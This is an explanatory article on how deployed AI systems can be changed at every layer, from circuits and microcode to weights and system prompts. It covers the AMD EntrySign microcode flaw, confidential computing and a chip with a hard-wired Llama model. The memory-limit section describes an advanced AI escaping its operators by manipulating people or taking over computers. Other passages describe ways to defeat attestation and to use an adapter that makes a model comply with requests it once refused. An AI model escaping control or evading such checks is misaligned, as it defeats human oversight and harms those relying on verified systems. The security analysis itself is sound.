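# Programmable hardware and limits on changing AI systems after deployment

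## What can be changed in a computer, and in an AI system, after delivery

Programmable hardware is any chip that follows instructions or settings that someone can replace after manufacture. Examples include ordinary processors and the graphics processors (GPUs) on which companies train and run AI models. Fixed-function hardware performs a task built into its circuits, which nobody can replace once the chip has left the factory. Nearly every AI system in use today runs on programmable hardware, so its developer or owner can alter the system after people have tested it and begun to rely on it. Besides reprogramming the chip, they can revise the software, the numbers that the model learned in training and the written instructions that steer it. Any such change to a system already in use is a post-deployment modification.

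These changes matter for safety because a test covers only the version tested. A hospital using a diagnostic program, or a driver whose car steers itself on the motorway, may be relying on tests run several updates ago. How much this matters depends on who can make a change, who checks it, who can see it and whether anyone can undo it. The answers differ greatly between parts of a computer, for reasons that go back to the first electronic machines.

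### Instructions as data

The earliest electronic computers kept no program in memory. An operator had to alter the wiring of Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1944, with plugs and switches to give it a new task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. ENIAC, which American engineers built to calculate artillery tables and finished in 1945, needed the same rewiring for every new job.

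In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "universal machine", which reads a description of any other computing machine and does what that machine would have done. One such machine can compute anything that is computable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, and the idea requires programs to be a form of data. Ten years later Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann turned this idea into a plan for an actual device in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*. They wrote that the instructions in a special-purpose machine are part of its structure, while an all-purpose machine needs somewhere to store them. If engineers write each instruction as a number, and the machine can distinguish instructions from ordinary numbers, one memory can hold both. A machine built this way is called a stored-program computer. The first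 general-purpose electronic one to work, the Manchester "Baby", ran a program of seventeen instructions on 21 June 1948.

Max Newman, the mathematician who founded the Manchester laboratory, gave an example that year in a lecture quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The memory can be pictured as a row of numbered houses with one number in each. An order to the machine consists of four numbers, such as 11, 13, 27, 4. The 4 means "add", so the machine adds the numbers in houses 11 and 13 and puts the sum in house 27. Replacing the 4 with a different number makes the same machine multiply or subtract instead, without any rewiring.

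A program can also rewrite its own orders, since they are only numbers. Burks and his colleagues wanted an order that would put a new memory location into an existing order, so that a single routine could work through data in different places. Turing told a London audience in 1947 that he wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and that letting it alter its own instructions would provide the mechanism. The designers of these machines therefore wanted them to be easy to change, even while running.

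### Fixed circuits and reconfigurable ones

Generality adds overhead because a processor has to fetch each instruction from memory and decode it before doing any useful work. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), in the strict sense of a chip for one task, avoids these steps because its circuits perform the task directly. (Some AI chips called ASICs, such as Google's TPUs, do run programs and so count as programmable.) Designers of an ASIC leave out every component that the task doesn't need, which saves chip area and power. But according to *FPGA-based Acceleration for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), such a chip cannot adjust quickly as AI models develop. Some designers accept this limitation and even build a model's weights into the chip.

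The field-programmable gate array (FPGA) falls between the two. It is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Its basic element is the look-up table, a tiny memory that lists the output for every combination of inputs. A table with two inputs needs four bits, as *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) illustrates. If those bits are 0, 0, 0, 1, the table computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Changing them to 0, 1, 1, 1 makes it compute OR. An FPGA has thousands or millions of these tables, plus switches that decide how they connect, and a single file, the bitstream, sets them all.

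Engineers can therefore change the circuit by loading a new bitstream, without replacing the silicon. They can also do this remotely, which *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) lists as one of the advantages of FPGAs over ASICs. Reconfigurable logic is slower and takes more components than the equivalent logic in an ASIC, but it costs far less to get started with. *A Quarter of a Century of Neuromorphic Architectures on FPGAs* (2025) puts the price of a capable FPGA at thousands of dollars and the cost of creating a comparable ASIC at a hundred to a thousand times that.

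The common type of FPGA loses its configuration when the power goes off. *SEU Hardened Multi-Context Spintronic FPGA* (2026) explains that the device has to keep the bitstream, the file that specifies its configuration, in a separate memory and reload it when power returns. Anyone who can replace that file can change the chip's circuit the next time it starts.

### The layers of a deployed AI system

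The lowest layer of an ordinary processor that anyone can change is the microcode, the instructions inside the chip that define how some of its machine instructions behave. For example, a programmer can move a block of text in memory with one instruction, which an x86 processor (the family that Intel and AMD make) carries out as a short loop of microcode.

In *Security Analysis of x86 Processor Microcode*, Chen and Ahn (2014) infer from patents, manuals and update files how manufacturers revise microcode. On the AMD chips they describe, read-only memory holds 3,072 lines of microcode and a small writable memory holds another 64. Eight registers can each hold the address of a line that needs replacing. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, it jumps to the writable memory and runs the new version. With so few registers and writable lines, an update can make only a few repairs.

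The writable memory is erased at every reset, so the update has to be loaded again each time, usually by the BIOS (the firmware that starts a PC) or the operating system. *The Linux Microcode Loader*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes reading the update from a file very early in start-up, and also an option to update a long-running machine without restarting it. Loading an update requires the same level of privilege as the operating system. A legitimate update lasts only as long as the file it is reloaded from. Chen and Ahn point out that a malicious update leaves no evidence in the processor for investigators to find afterwards.

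Firmware, the software that starts and controls a device's hardware, is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. A definition from NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as often permanent and rarely or never updated. That description fits a cheap appliance better than an AI accelerator, a chip that does the heavy arithmetic for AI models. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that several components within one accelerator typically have their own firmware, and they consider reprogramming some of it through updates. Firmware also runs beneath the operating system, where a malicious change can persist and evade the usual security tools, according to *Firmware Resiliency*, from the open-source project OpenPRoT.

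The next layer is the operating system and other ordinary software, which an administrator can replace at will. Above these, an AI system has layers that a conventional computer lacks. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator, the business that offers the model to users, gives the model before any user's message. Connected tools are the search engines, databases and other programs that the model can call.

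| Layer | Who can normally change it | Does the change survive a restart? | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Nobody, if they are fixed; on an FPGA, whoever can load a bitstream | An FPGA comes back with whatever bitstream is in its storage | For fixed circuits, a laboratory that can image the chip; for an FPGA, anyone who can inspect the bitstream |
| Microcode | The processor's maker writes updates; the BIOS or operating system loads them | Not in the chip; the machine must reload it | An administrator who reads the revision number while the machine is on |
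| Firmware | The device's maker, on devices that insist on signed updates | Yes | The device itself, if it checks at start-up; the operating system often cannot |
| Operating system and other software | The machine's administrator | Yes | Administrators and security software |
| Weights | The developer, or anyone able to overwrite the file | Yes, if the new file replaces the old one in storage | Someone who compares the file with a known copy or repeats the tests |
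| System prompt | The operator | Yes; the software sends it again with each conversation | The operator; users may see only a change in behaviour |
| Connected tools | The owner of each tool, often another company | Yes | The tool's owner; the operator only by watching the results |

The items in the table get much easier to change towards the bottom. Changing a fixed circuit means replacing the chip, while editing a system prompt takes a text editor and perhaps a minute. The last row is awkward because a search company can change what its service returns, and so change how someone else's AI system behaves, without any action by the model's developer or the operator.

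### Why replacing weights needs no new hardware

Newman's houses are enough to show what weights are to a processor. Take a toy mail filter with two weights, and let 5 be the code for "multiply". House 11 holds the weight for links in a message, 2. House 12 holds the weight for senders already in the recipient's address book, −5. Houses 13 and 14 describe one incoming message, which has 3 links and a known sender, so they hold 3 and 1. The program computes a score with three orders:

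- 11, 13, 27, 5 multiplies 2 by 3 and puts 6 in house 27.
- 12, 14, 28, 5 multiplies −5 by 1 and puts −5 in house 28.
- 27, 28, 29, 4 adds the two and puts 1 in house 29.

If the filter blocks anything that scores above 3, this message gets through. If someone then replaces the −5 in house 12 with 0, the same three orders run on the same chip, but the score comes out at 6 and the filter blocks a message from a friend.

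A large language model has billions of weights where the filter has two, and it does a far longer chain of arithmetic, but its weights are also numbers stored in memory. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, changes those numbers. A developer can also swap in a different model. The system prompt is input, like the contents of houses 13 and 14, so changing it can change the result while the program and weights stay the same. Even on an FPGA, where engineers can shape the circuit around a particular network, the weights can be stored in memory blocks next to the logic, according to *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026).

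An inspector has to look at house 12 to find the change, because the swap alters nothing in the chip, the firmware or the mail filter's program.

### How a device checks what it runs

Manufacturers protect the lower layers with a series of checks, and the first step happens before the device receives the new code. The manufacturer runs the firmware file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the owner of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since.

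Secure boot checks that signature at start-up. *BOLT* (2025), a design for secure accelerators, sets out the sequence for an FPGA. When the power comes on, the chip first runs its boot ROM, which is code that nobody can change. It then loads the signed, encrypted bitstream from external storage, checks the signature against a public key held in the chip's one-time fuses, and decrypts the bitstream only if the check succeeds. In a computer with more layers, each piece of code that passes can check the next in the same way, which engineers call a chain of trust.

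Old firmware keeps its valid signature even after someone finds a security hole in it, so an attacker could install the old version and use the hole. Rollback protection prevents this. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, the device runs only firmware whose version number is greater than a value stored in secure memory. This also makes a bad update harder to undo. An owner who dislikes the new version may be unable to go back to the old one and must wait for the maker to sign a newer one.

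All of this happens inside the device, where a regulator or customer elsewhere can't see it. Remote attestation lets them check what the device is running. They send the device a new random number, and it replies with a signed report containing that number, which shows that the report isn't an old one being replayed. The report also contains fingerprints of the device's firmware and software, which the regulator or customer compares with those of approved versions. Petrie and Aarne describe trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, as a source of such evidence, and they call it "difficult-to-fake" rather than impossible to fake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI chips also report how much computation they have done, which other chips they connect to and where they are.

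These checks are a serious obstacle to an attacker who works over a network, but someone with physical access to the device has more options. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that an unsigned file passes. O'Gara and colleagues count resistance to tampering among the problems still to solve. There are also gaps that don't involve physical tampering. Chen and Ahn objected that the chain of trust doesn't account for security holes within the embedded firmware itself.

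A signature also proves only that somebody with the key approved the code, which may still be bad. Attestation covers only what the device measures. If the attestation report includes the firmware and the operating system but leaves out the weights, it will look the same before and after someone replaces the model.

### Two opposing worries

The first worry is that a system people can change may no longer be the one they checked. Microcode is the extreme case, since everything above it depends on the processor working as documented. Chen and Ahn argued in 2014 that a malicious update could alter existing instructions, including those for encryption, and so bypass every security rule that software enforces. In 2025, a flaw in AMD's processors showed that the danger was real. Even without an attacker, a developer who fine-tunes a model to be better at one thing can make it worse at another,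 and the old test results won't show it.

The opposite worry is that if nobody can change a system, nobody can fix its faults. Intel faced this problem in 1994, when its Pentium turned out to give wrong answers to certain divisions and owners could not fix the chip with a download. Chen and Ahn date the spread of writable microcode memory to the years just after that episode, starting with Intel's Pentium Pro in 1995. AMD followed in 1999 with its K7 generation, but the chip's self-test failed to check the new memory properly, and this flaw was added to the list of the chip's faults.

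Blocking all changes is therefore a poor answer to the first worry, and the standard guidance doesn't recommend it. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), written for NIST, asks manufacturers to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover from them. Recovery usually means overwriting a bad copy with a good one, which is itself a change, so a device that blocked all changes would not meet the guidelines.

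Designers cannot make everything changeable, because secure boot has to start from something that an attacker cannot rewrite. The boot ROM and the fuses are therefore permanent, and so is any mistake in them. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020), cited in *Patching FPGAs* (2024), reported a similar problem: a full break of the encryption that protects bitstreams on the 7-Series FPGAs of the chip maker Xilinx. Owners can load a new circuit into one of these chips at any time, but the fault was in the part that does the loading, which cannot be changed.

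## Rewriting a processor's instructions: the AMD microcode flaw of 2025

In February 2025 Google's security team announced that it could write its own microcode for AMD processors and get the chips to accept it. As with the Xilinx FPGAs, the flaw, now known as EntrySign, was in the part of the chip that checks updates. But AMD could fix this one with an update instead of new chips, because new microcode can override the checking routine. Intel's experience in 1994 shows why processor makers want to be able to repair chips with updates.

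### The chip that Intel had to replace

Intel's Pentium had a fault in its floating-point unit, the circuit that does arithmetic on decimal numbers, that made some divisions come out slightly wrong. Intel (1994) estimated that this happened once in every nine billion random pairs of numbers, and said almost no one would ever run into it. At first the company asked owners what they used their computers for and replaced the chip only if it thought they needed a new one. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Takes $475-Million Earnings Hit* (1995) reported that many users were furious that Intel had known about the fault and kept quiet. IBM stopped shipping PCs with the chip in December, and on 20 December Intel apologised and offered a free replacement to any owner who asked, for the life of the computer.

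Intel's 1994 annual report gives the cost as a pretax charge of $475 million, an estimate that covered unsold faulty chips as well as replacements for customers. Intel's net profit for the whole quarter was $372 million. Intel considered the fault trivial, but it had to pay this much because it could not correct chips it had already sold.

In 1997 Intel confirmed another arithmetic fault, this time in the Pentium Pro and Pentium II, which sometimes made errors when converting numbers to integers. Intel expected software companies to issue upgrades that would deal with the fault, and did not expect to replace any chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* (1997). This isn't a clean example of a microcode repair, because the upgrades were to come from software companies, but it does show how much less a fault costs when a download can fix it.

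Makers have to expect such faults because the design of a modern processor runs to millions of lines of code, and nobody has a method for proving a design of that size correct. Microcode updates can also change more than the instructions that microcode defines. Chen and Ahn describe a field in AMD's updates that makes the processor run some of the new microcode as soon as it loads. They think AMD uses this to change internal settings, for example to switch off an optimisation that mishandles the cache. By 2014 microcode also managed power-saving states and the instructions that run virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). A maker can therefore repair a great deal through an update, and an attacker who can load one can interfere with just as much.

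### What AMD's signature check was meant to guarantee

The signature check is meant to ensure that only AMD can write microcode for its chips. *EntrySign*, a conference talk by Rizzo, Janke and colleagues from the Google team, describes microcode as a level of privilege beyond the operating system's, with maximum control over the processor core.

The chips belong to AMD's Zen family, which includes Ryzen processors for PCs and EPYC processors for servers. When a Zen chip receives a microcode update, it checks that the public key belongs to AMD and that the signature matches the microcode. Both checks rely on a fingerprint, which works only if nobody can produce different data with the same fingerprint. If someone can, the chip will accept their key as AMD's or their microcode as signed by AMD.

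AMD calculated the fingerprints with CMAC, a message authentication code. Two parties who share a secret key use such a code to confirm that nobody has altered the messages between them, and it protects them against people who don't have the key. Fingerprints should instead be calculated with a hash function, which has no key and has to withstand people who know everything about how it works. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a thread on the Openwall security mailing list, quotes Google's explanation of why CMAC is unsuitable for fingerprints. Anyone with the key can follow the intermediate values of the calculation and work out a correction that restores the original output, even if the rest of the input is completely different.

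A toy code for messages made of digits shows the problem. Start at 0. For each digit, add it to the running total, multiply by a secret number and keep only the last digit of the result. Suppose the secret is 3 and the message is 2, 5:

- 0 + 2 = 2, and 2 × 3 = 6.
- 6 + 5 = 11, and 11 × 3 = 33, so the code is 3.

Suppose a forger who knows the secret wants a message that starts with 9 and has the same code as the genuine one. After the 9, the total is 7 (from 9 × 3 = 27). Adding 4 makes it 11, which was the genuine message's total before the last multiplication, so the message 9, 4 also has the code 3. The 4 serves only to make the codes match. CMAC uses a strong cipher instead of multiplication, but someone who has the key can still forge a message this way.

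### How a published example became the key

Every Zen processor must calculate the same fingerprint for the same update, so all of them must contain the same key. An attacker who extracts it from one chip can use it against all the others. Google's team listed several ways to extract it, such as reading the chip's permanent memory with an electron microscope or measuring its power consumption while it checks an update. They considered it safe to assume that no such key would stay secret forever.

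The key was already public. The team examined an old Zen 1 chip and recognised its key as the example printed in NIST's publication on CMAC. AMD kept using that key until at least Zen 4. The team used it to forge public keys with the same fingerprint as AMD's real one. They also made a microcode update with the same signature as a message AMD had signed.

In the Openwall discussion, Solar Designer guessed that AMD's engineers chose a standard key because others had tested it and they didn't realize its secrecy would matter. If they had, he wrote, they probably wouldn't have chosen CMAC. This is his inference, not AMD's account, but it is plausible. A hash function doesn't depend on a secret, so an engineer who thought of CMAC as a hash function would have seen no harm in using a published key, and a published example comes with correct answers to test against. A secret key would have made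 the attack harder but wouldn't have fixed the design.

### The instruction that always returned 4

Google's public demonstration changed RDRAND, an instruction that programs use to get a random number from the processor, often for encryption. With Google's update loaded, RDRAND returned 4 every time.

heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* reported that this weakens any encryption that relies on the instruction. That would be true of an attacker's version, but Google's was deliberately harmless. RDRAND also sets a flag that tells the program whether the number is valid, and the test update marked every 4 as invalid, so a properly written program would reject it. According to the advisory, which Solar Designer posted in full, the team tested this on a Milan server processor (the third EPYC generation) and a Ryzen 9 chip. The team said it could make arbitrary updates for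 Zen 1 to Zen 4, so an attacker could simply have marked the 4s as valid.

An attacker needs administrator rights at the level of the operating system's core (ring 0) on the physical machine. A cloud provider's administrators have this access, as does an intruder who has taken over the host, but a customer renting a virtual machine doesn't. The malicious microcode also disappears when the machine restarts, which Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* gives as a reason for somewhat less alarm. This is only slightly reassuring, because an attacker who still has administrator rights can load the microcode again.

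### From report to fix

Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024. AMD sent a fix to its customers, under embargo, on 17 December. These customers were mostly motherboard and server makers, which had to turn the fix into BIOS updates for their own products.

News of the fix got out early, in January 2025, when Asus mentioned it on a public download page. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, noticed the mention, and Asus removed it within a day or so. Ormandy wrote on the mailing list that this was the first time he had been allowed to see the patch, and that AMD had been "really excruciating to deal with".

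Google and AMD announced the flaw on 3 February, 131 days after the report and 48 days after the fix went out (46 by Google's count). Google held back the technical details and its tools until 5 March to give operators of protected cloud services time to update. A Google spokesperson told Culafi (2025, *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*) that the flaw was no more urgent than others with a similar severity score, but that Google had to handle it quickly and privately to keep those services trustworthy.

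The first announcement covered Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD added Zen 5, its newest generation, to its bulletin on 7 April, but still listed the fix for its Zen 5 server chips, code-named Turin, as due later that month. For two months, an owner of a Zen 5 machine who read the bulletin would have concluded that it didn't apply. A second vulnerability record followed in June for the flaw's broader effects outside protected virtual machines. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-36347* (2025), a copy of that record in a public database, lists 46 affected product lines. Nearly all are ordinary processors, but one is the Instinct MI300A, an accelerator for AI and scientific computing that has Zen cores and a GPU in the same package.

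### Repairing the part that checks repairs

The faulty routine is in the processor's read-only memory, so AMD can't remove it from chips it has already sold. AMD's fix loads a new routine that uses a secure hash function. It also updates the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, so that the new routine is in place before the main cores can accept any other microcode. The machine has to apply the fix again each time it starts because the old routine is still in the chip.

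The repair therefore has to come through the BIOS, which runs before the operating system. Chen and Ahn noted in 2014 that owners rarely update the BIOS, which is why operating systems had started loading microcode themselves. But an operating system update can't fully fix EntrySign, according to *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from the makers of the Linux system Ubuntu. Machines with an old BIOS also can't verify AMD's new signature format, so the last microcode they can load is from October 2025. An owner who skips the BIOS update stays exposed to EntrySign and misses AMD's later microcode repairs for other faults.

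Owners who installed the fix on AMD's two oldest EPYC generations, Naples and Rome, can no longer load new microcode into a running machine, so every later update requires a restart. Linux developers also changed the kernel to reject AMD updates whose fingerprints aren't on its list. This helps when someone slips a bad file onto an honest administrator's machine, but a dishonest administrator can run a kernel without the check.

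### Which AI guarantees depend on the processor

EntrySign makes little difference to an ordinary cloud AI service, because someone with administrator rights on the host can already read the prompts, copy the weights or swap the model. Custom microcode would only help that person hide more effectively.

The exception is confidential computing, which is meant to keep out the administrator. It runs the customer's program in a trusted execution environment. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that such an environment can stop the cloud provider from seeing the computation. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts a virtual machine's memory and protects it from tampering. heise online points out that users are supposed to have to trust only the processor's maker. With EntrySign, that was no longer enough, because the administrator could alter the processor as well. The need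 for administrator rights is reassuring about most flaws, but not about one that affects a system meant to exclude the administrator.

AI companies have begun to use this technology so that customers can send private data to a model without revealing it to whoever runs the machine. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of the encrypted link between processor and GPU at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

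The GPU does most of the arithmetic, but NVIDIA's confidential GPUs also need a trusted environment on the host processor, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a machine with an Intel processor, where the processor and the GPU each produce a signed report and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the reports pass verification. On an AMD machine, SEV-SNP provides the trusted environment and the processor's report. Google Cloud, for example, offers confidential machines that combine NVIDIA GPUs with Turin processors, the Zen 5 chips that AMD added late to its list.

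In such a machine, the prompt arrives in the processor's memory before it goes to the GPU, and malicious microcode could read it there no matter how secure the GPU is. The table shows how the same reasoning applies to other promises a provider might make about an AI workload.

| Promise to the customer | Could malicious processor microcode break it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider cannot read prompts or answers | Yes | Both pass through the virtual machine on the processor |
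| The provider cannot copy the weights | Yes, if they pass through the processor unencrypted | The virtual machine usually loads them and sends them to the GPU |
| The approved software is running as written | Yes | The files can be unchanged while the instructions they use behave differently |
| The GPU is genuine and has approved firmware | Not directly | The GPU signs its own report, though software on the processor may be what checks it |
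| The weights file is the one the developer released | No, if the customer compares fingerprints on another, trusted machine | The comparison doesn't involve the affected processor |
| The model's answers are accurate and safe | This was never part of the guarantee | Attestation identifies software and doesn't test its behaviour |

Some services run on hardware from more than one maker. Google's Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on private data from users' devices, relies on an AMD-based trusted environment, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). A technical brief from Google adds that the language models themselves run on Google's own TPU chips, with separate protections that Google considers comparable. A flaw in AMD's microcode would therefore directly threaten the parts of the service that run on AMD processors, and the TPUs only indirectly.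 The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the service for Google, but the AMD platform was outside the scope of its review. Audits often stop at the processor, which leaves customers relying on AMD at that level.

AMD says customers can check whether a provider has installed the fix by reading their protected virtual machine's attestation report, which includes version numbers for the processor's firmware. This helps customers who can't inspect the provider's BIOS, but they can trust the report only if the key that signs it is secure. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract, with software alone, the root secret behind the attestation key on AMD's Milan processors. An attacker with that secret could sign a report that lists a newer firmware version than the machine is running. Schneier also describes TEE.fail, an attack from October 2025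 that works against AMD, Intel and NVIDIA protections. It takes about three minutes, but the attacker must place a small device between a memory chip and its slot and control the operating system's kernel.

### The case for and against replaceable microcode

No one is known to have used EntrySign in a real attack. AMD had received no reports of one by June 2025, according to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a server maker's notice reproducing AMD's summary. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the broader flaw that July and also recorded no exploitation, though it rated the potential technical impact as "total". The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it would be for most flaws, because malicious microcode leaves no trace after a restart. But few people could carry out such an attack. A cloud provider that attacked its own customers would risk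 its business, so the likelier attackers are a rogue employee or an intruder who already controls the host.

The stronger objection to replaceable microcode is that almost nobody outside the manufacturer can check it. Borrello, Easdon and colleagues (2023) write in *CustomProcessingUnit* that makers keep the details confidential, which prevents independent auditing. Red Hat, which distributes these updates, says in its *CVE-2024-56161* advisory that it has "very limited to no visibility" into the files and in most cases just passes them on. The secrecy probably also helped EntrySign last as long as it did. A cryptographer reading the routine would recognise that using CMAC as a hash function is a mistake, yet AMD repeated it from Zen 1 to Zen 5.

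The EntrySign flaw helped outsiders see more of how AMD's microcode works. Google's team published tools for writing Zen microcode, and a 2025 programming contest challenged entrants to use the flaw to run programs built for RISC-V, a different family of processors, on AMD's chips. Installing the fix prevents both researchers and attackers from using the flaw.

Even so, the case for replaceable microcode is stronger. A Zen processor with permanent microcode would have been immune to EntrySign, but owners would have had to live with any serious fault in its instructions or replace the chip, as with the Pentium. Makers find such faults regularly. Tom's Hardware cites the instability of Intel's Raptor Lake processors as a recent problem that Intel addressed with new microcode. AMD could also have avoided the errors behind EntrySign, since secure hash functions were widely available when it designed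 the first Zen chips.

The restriction on Naples and Rome suggests a possible compromise, in which microcode can change only while the machine is starting. The maker could still repair its chips, and an intruder who took over a running system would also have to get into the BIOS to alter the processor. But a cloud provider would have to restart every affected server for each repair, so it would be tempted to delay repairs.

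## Hardware that cannot be reprogrammed: memory limits and models built into chips

A processor that accepts new microcode only at start-up can still change. Some designers prevent this by building the task into the circuits. Some people who fear advanced AI would go further and keep every computer too small to run it. Safety would then depend on a physical limit instead of on trust in whoever controls the updates.

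### Computers too small to be dangerous

Supporters of a memory limit fear that an AI that matches or exceeds people at most things could escape from its operators by manipulating people, manipulating its physical surroundings or taking over other computers. Manipulating people probably takes fluent language, and manipulating the surroundings takes some ability to simulate them. Both need memory, so a computer with too little of it could run any program safely, without anyone having to inspect the program.

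The Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, has 64 KiB of memory, or 65,536 bytes. Dividing that among a typical vocabulary of 20,000 words leaves about three bytes per word, too few to spell most of them, let alone record what they mean. A useful physics simulation doesn't fit either. Simulating a cube of 1,000 particles, ten along each side, takes 72,000 bytes if the program stores nine four-byte numbers for each particle at both the start and the end.

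For larger machines the estimates are much less certain:

| Computer | Memory | Operations per second | Estimated danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 25 thousand | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer of 1975 | 8 MiB | 160 million | Probably safe |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobby computer | 4 GiB | 13.5 billion | Unknown; thousands together are probably dangerous |
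| IBM's Watson (2011) | 16 TiB | 80 trillion | Probably dangerous |
| One of the ten fastest supercomputers | 1,000 TiB | 60,000 trillion | Almost certainly dangerous |

The Cray-1 counts as probably safe because desktop computers have matched it since the late 1990s and nobody has built a general AI on one. This evidence covers only the methods people have tried so far, and a better method could overturn the conclusion. The last row relies on a guess that 20,000 trillion operations a second would be enough to imitate a human brain, which nobody has done. The first and last machines differ in speed by a factor of 2.4 trillion, and no theory narrows that gap. One suggestion is to find the smallest computer that can play chess or Go at expert level, since that experiment is harmless.

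Storage counts too, because a program can use a rewritable disk as slower extra memory. Supporters of limits therefore consider write-once media, such as paper tape and recordable CDs, safer than hard drives or magnetic tape of the same capacity. A program that has filled a write-once disc can't reuse the space for its next calculation.

The practical objections are severe. Owners can connect many small computers, so the legal limit would have to be perhaps a thousand times below the dangerous level. Computer viruses spread without fluent language or any simulation, so the machines would also have to stay off networks. People already own computers that exceed the limit. A GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does about 73 trillion operations a second, nearly as many as Watson, though it has far less memory. A government would have to collect existing machines as well as stop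 the production of new ones, and supporters admit that this might just create a black market.

The limit also depends on the computer having an ordinary processor. A computer with 64 KiB of memory could do a great deal if its circuits contained a language model, and a chip with a language model built into its circuits now exists.

### A language model in fixed circuits

In February 2026 the Canadian startup Taalas presented the HC1, a chip with Llama 3.1 8B built into it. This is one of Meta's downloadable Llama language models and has 8 billion weights. An ordinary AI chip keeps the weights in memory and fetches them repeatedly as it generates an answer. On the HC1 the weights are part of the hardware, next to the circuits that do arithmetic with them.

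In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says the company's chip produces 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best, while using a tenth of the power. Taalas measured its own chip and Nvidia's, and took the figures for other rivals from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. There is little independent confirmation. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, found the public demonstration so fast that a video of it "would look more like a screenshot", which supports the claim that the chip is very fast but doesn't confirm the exact figure.

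*AI inference cast in silicon* (heise online) calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator. It doesn't compete with the best AI systems, and the model built into it was already 19 months old when the chip came out. Bajic told The Next Platform (2026) that the next generation could hold up to 20 billion weights per chip, so a model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips. Taalas planned to build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, into that generation.

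AMD, which repairs its own processors with replaceable microcode, has agreed to buy Taalas. It announced the agreement in August and said it would combine the technology with its GPUs (AMD, 2026). The Russian news report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) puts the price at up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions. AMD has not said which products will use the technology or when.

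### What fixed weights prevent

An intruder who breaks into a server with an HC1 can't overwrite the model, and neither can Taalas. Nobody can fine-tune the built-in weights on that chip or swap in a newer model under the old name. Weights tested once therefore stay the same for as long as the chip works, which is a stronger guarantee than a signature check can give.

But the operator can still rewrite the system prompt and connect the model to new tools. Bajic also lists two adjustable features of the chip itself. One is the size of the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. The other is support for low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which are small sets of extra weights.

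The weights in one part of a model form a large table of numbers, W, which the model multiplies by that part's input, x. An adapter leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A, so the output becomes Wx + BAx. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. B might have only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, so together they would hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. The HC1 has some rewritable memory, and Bajic told The Next Platform that this memory can hold adapters.

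A small addition can change the behavior of a model whose weights are fixed, as the toy mail filter from the first section shows. Suppose a manufacturer etches the filter's two weights into a chip, 2 for links and −5 for a known sender, and an adapter in rewritable memory adds 5 to the second weight. The message with three links from a friend now scores 6 − 5 + 5 = 6, and the filter blocks it, just as it did when someone replaced the −5 with 0. An inspector who examined the etched weights under a microscope would find them unchanged.

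A real adapter has far too few parameters to turn one model into any other. But The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* describes "endless possibilities" for adapters, even with an old Llama model. These presumably include training an adapter to make the model comply with requests it used to refuse. Customers who use the model over the internet can't tell which chip is running it. To show them that nothing has changed, an operator would have to report fingerprints of the adapter and the system prompt, and customers would need remote attestation to trust the report.

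### When the flaw is in the silicon

Suppose researchers find, a year after manufacture, that a model built into a chip writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. The operator could train an adapter to correct it, add an instruction to the system prompt or put a filter in front of the model. These may work well, but the faulty weights remain in the chip, and anyone who removes the correction brings the fault back. Zen processors have a similar problem, since AMD's fix for EntrySign has to load again at every start.

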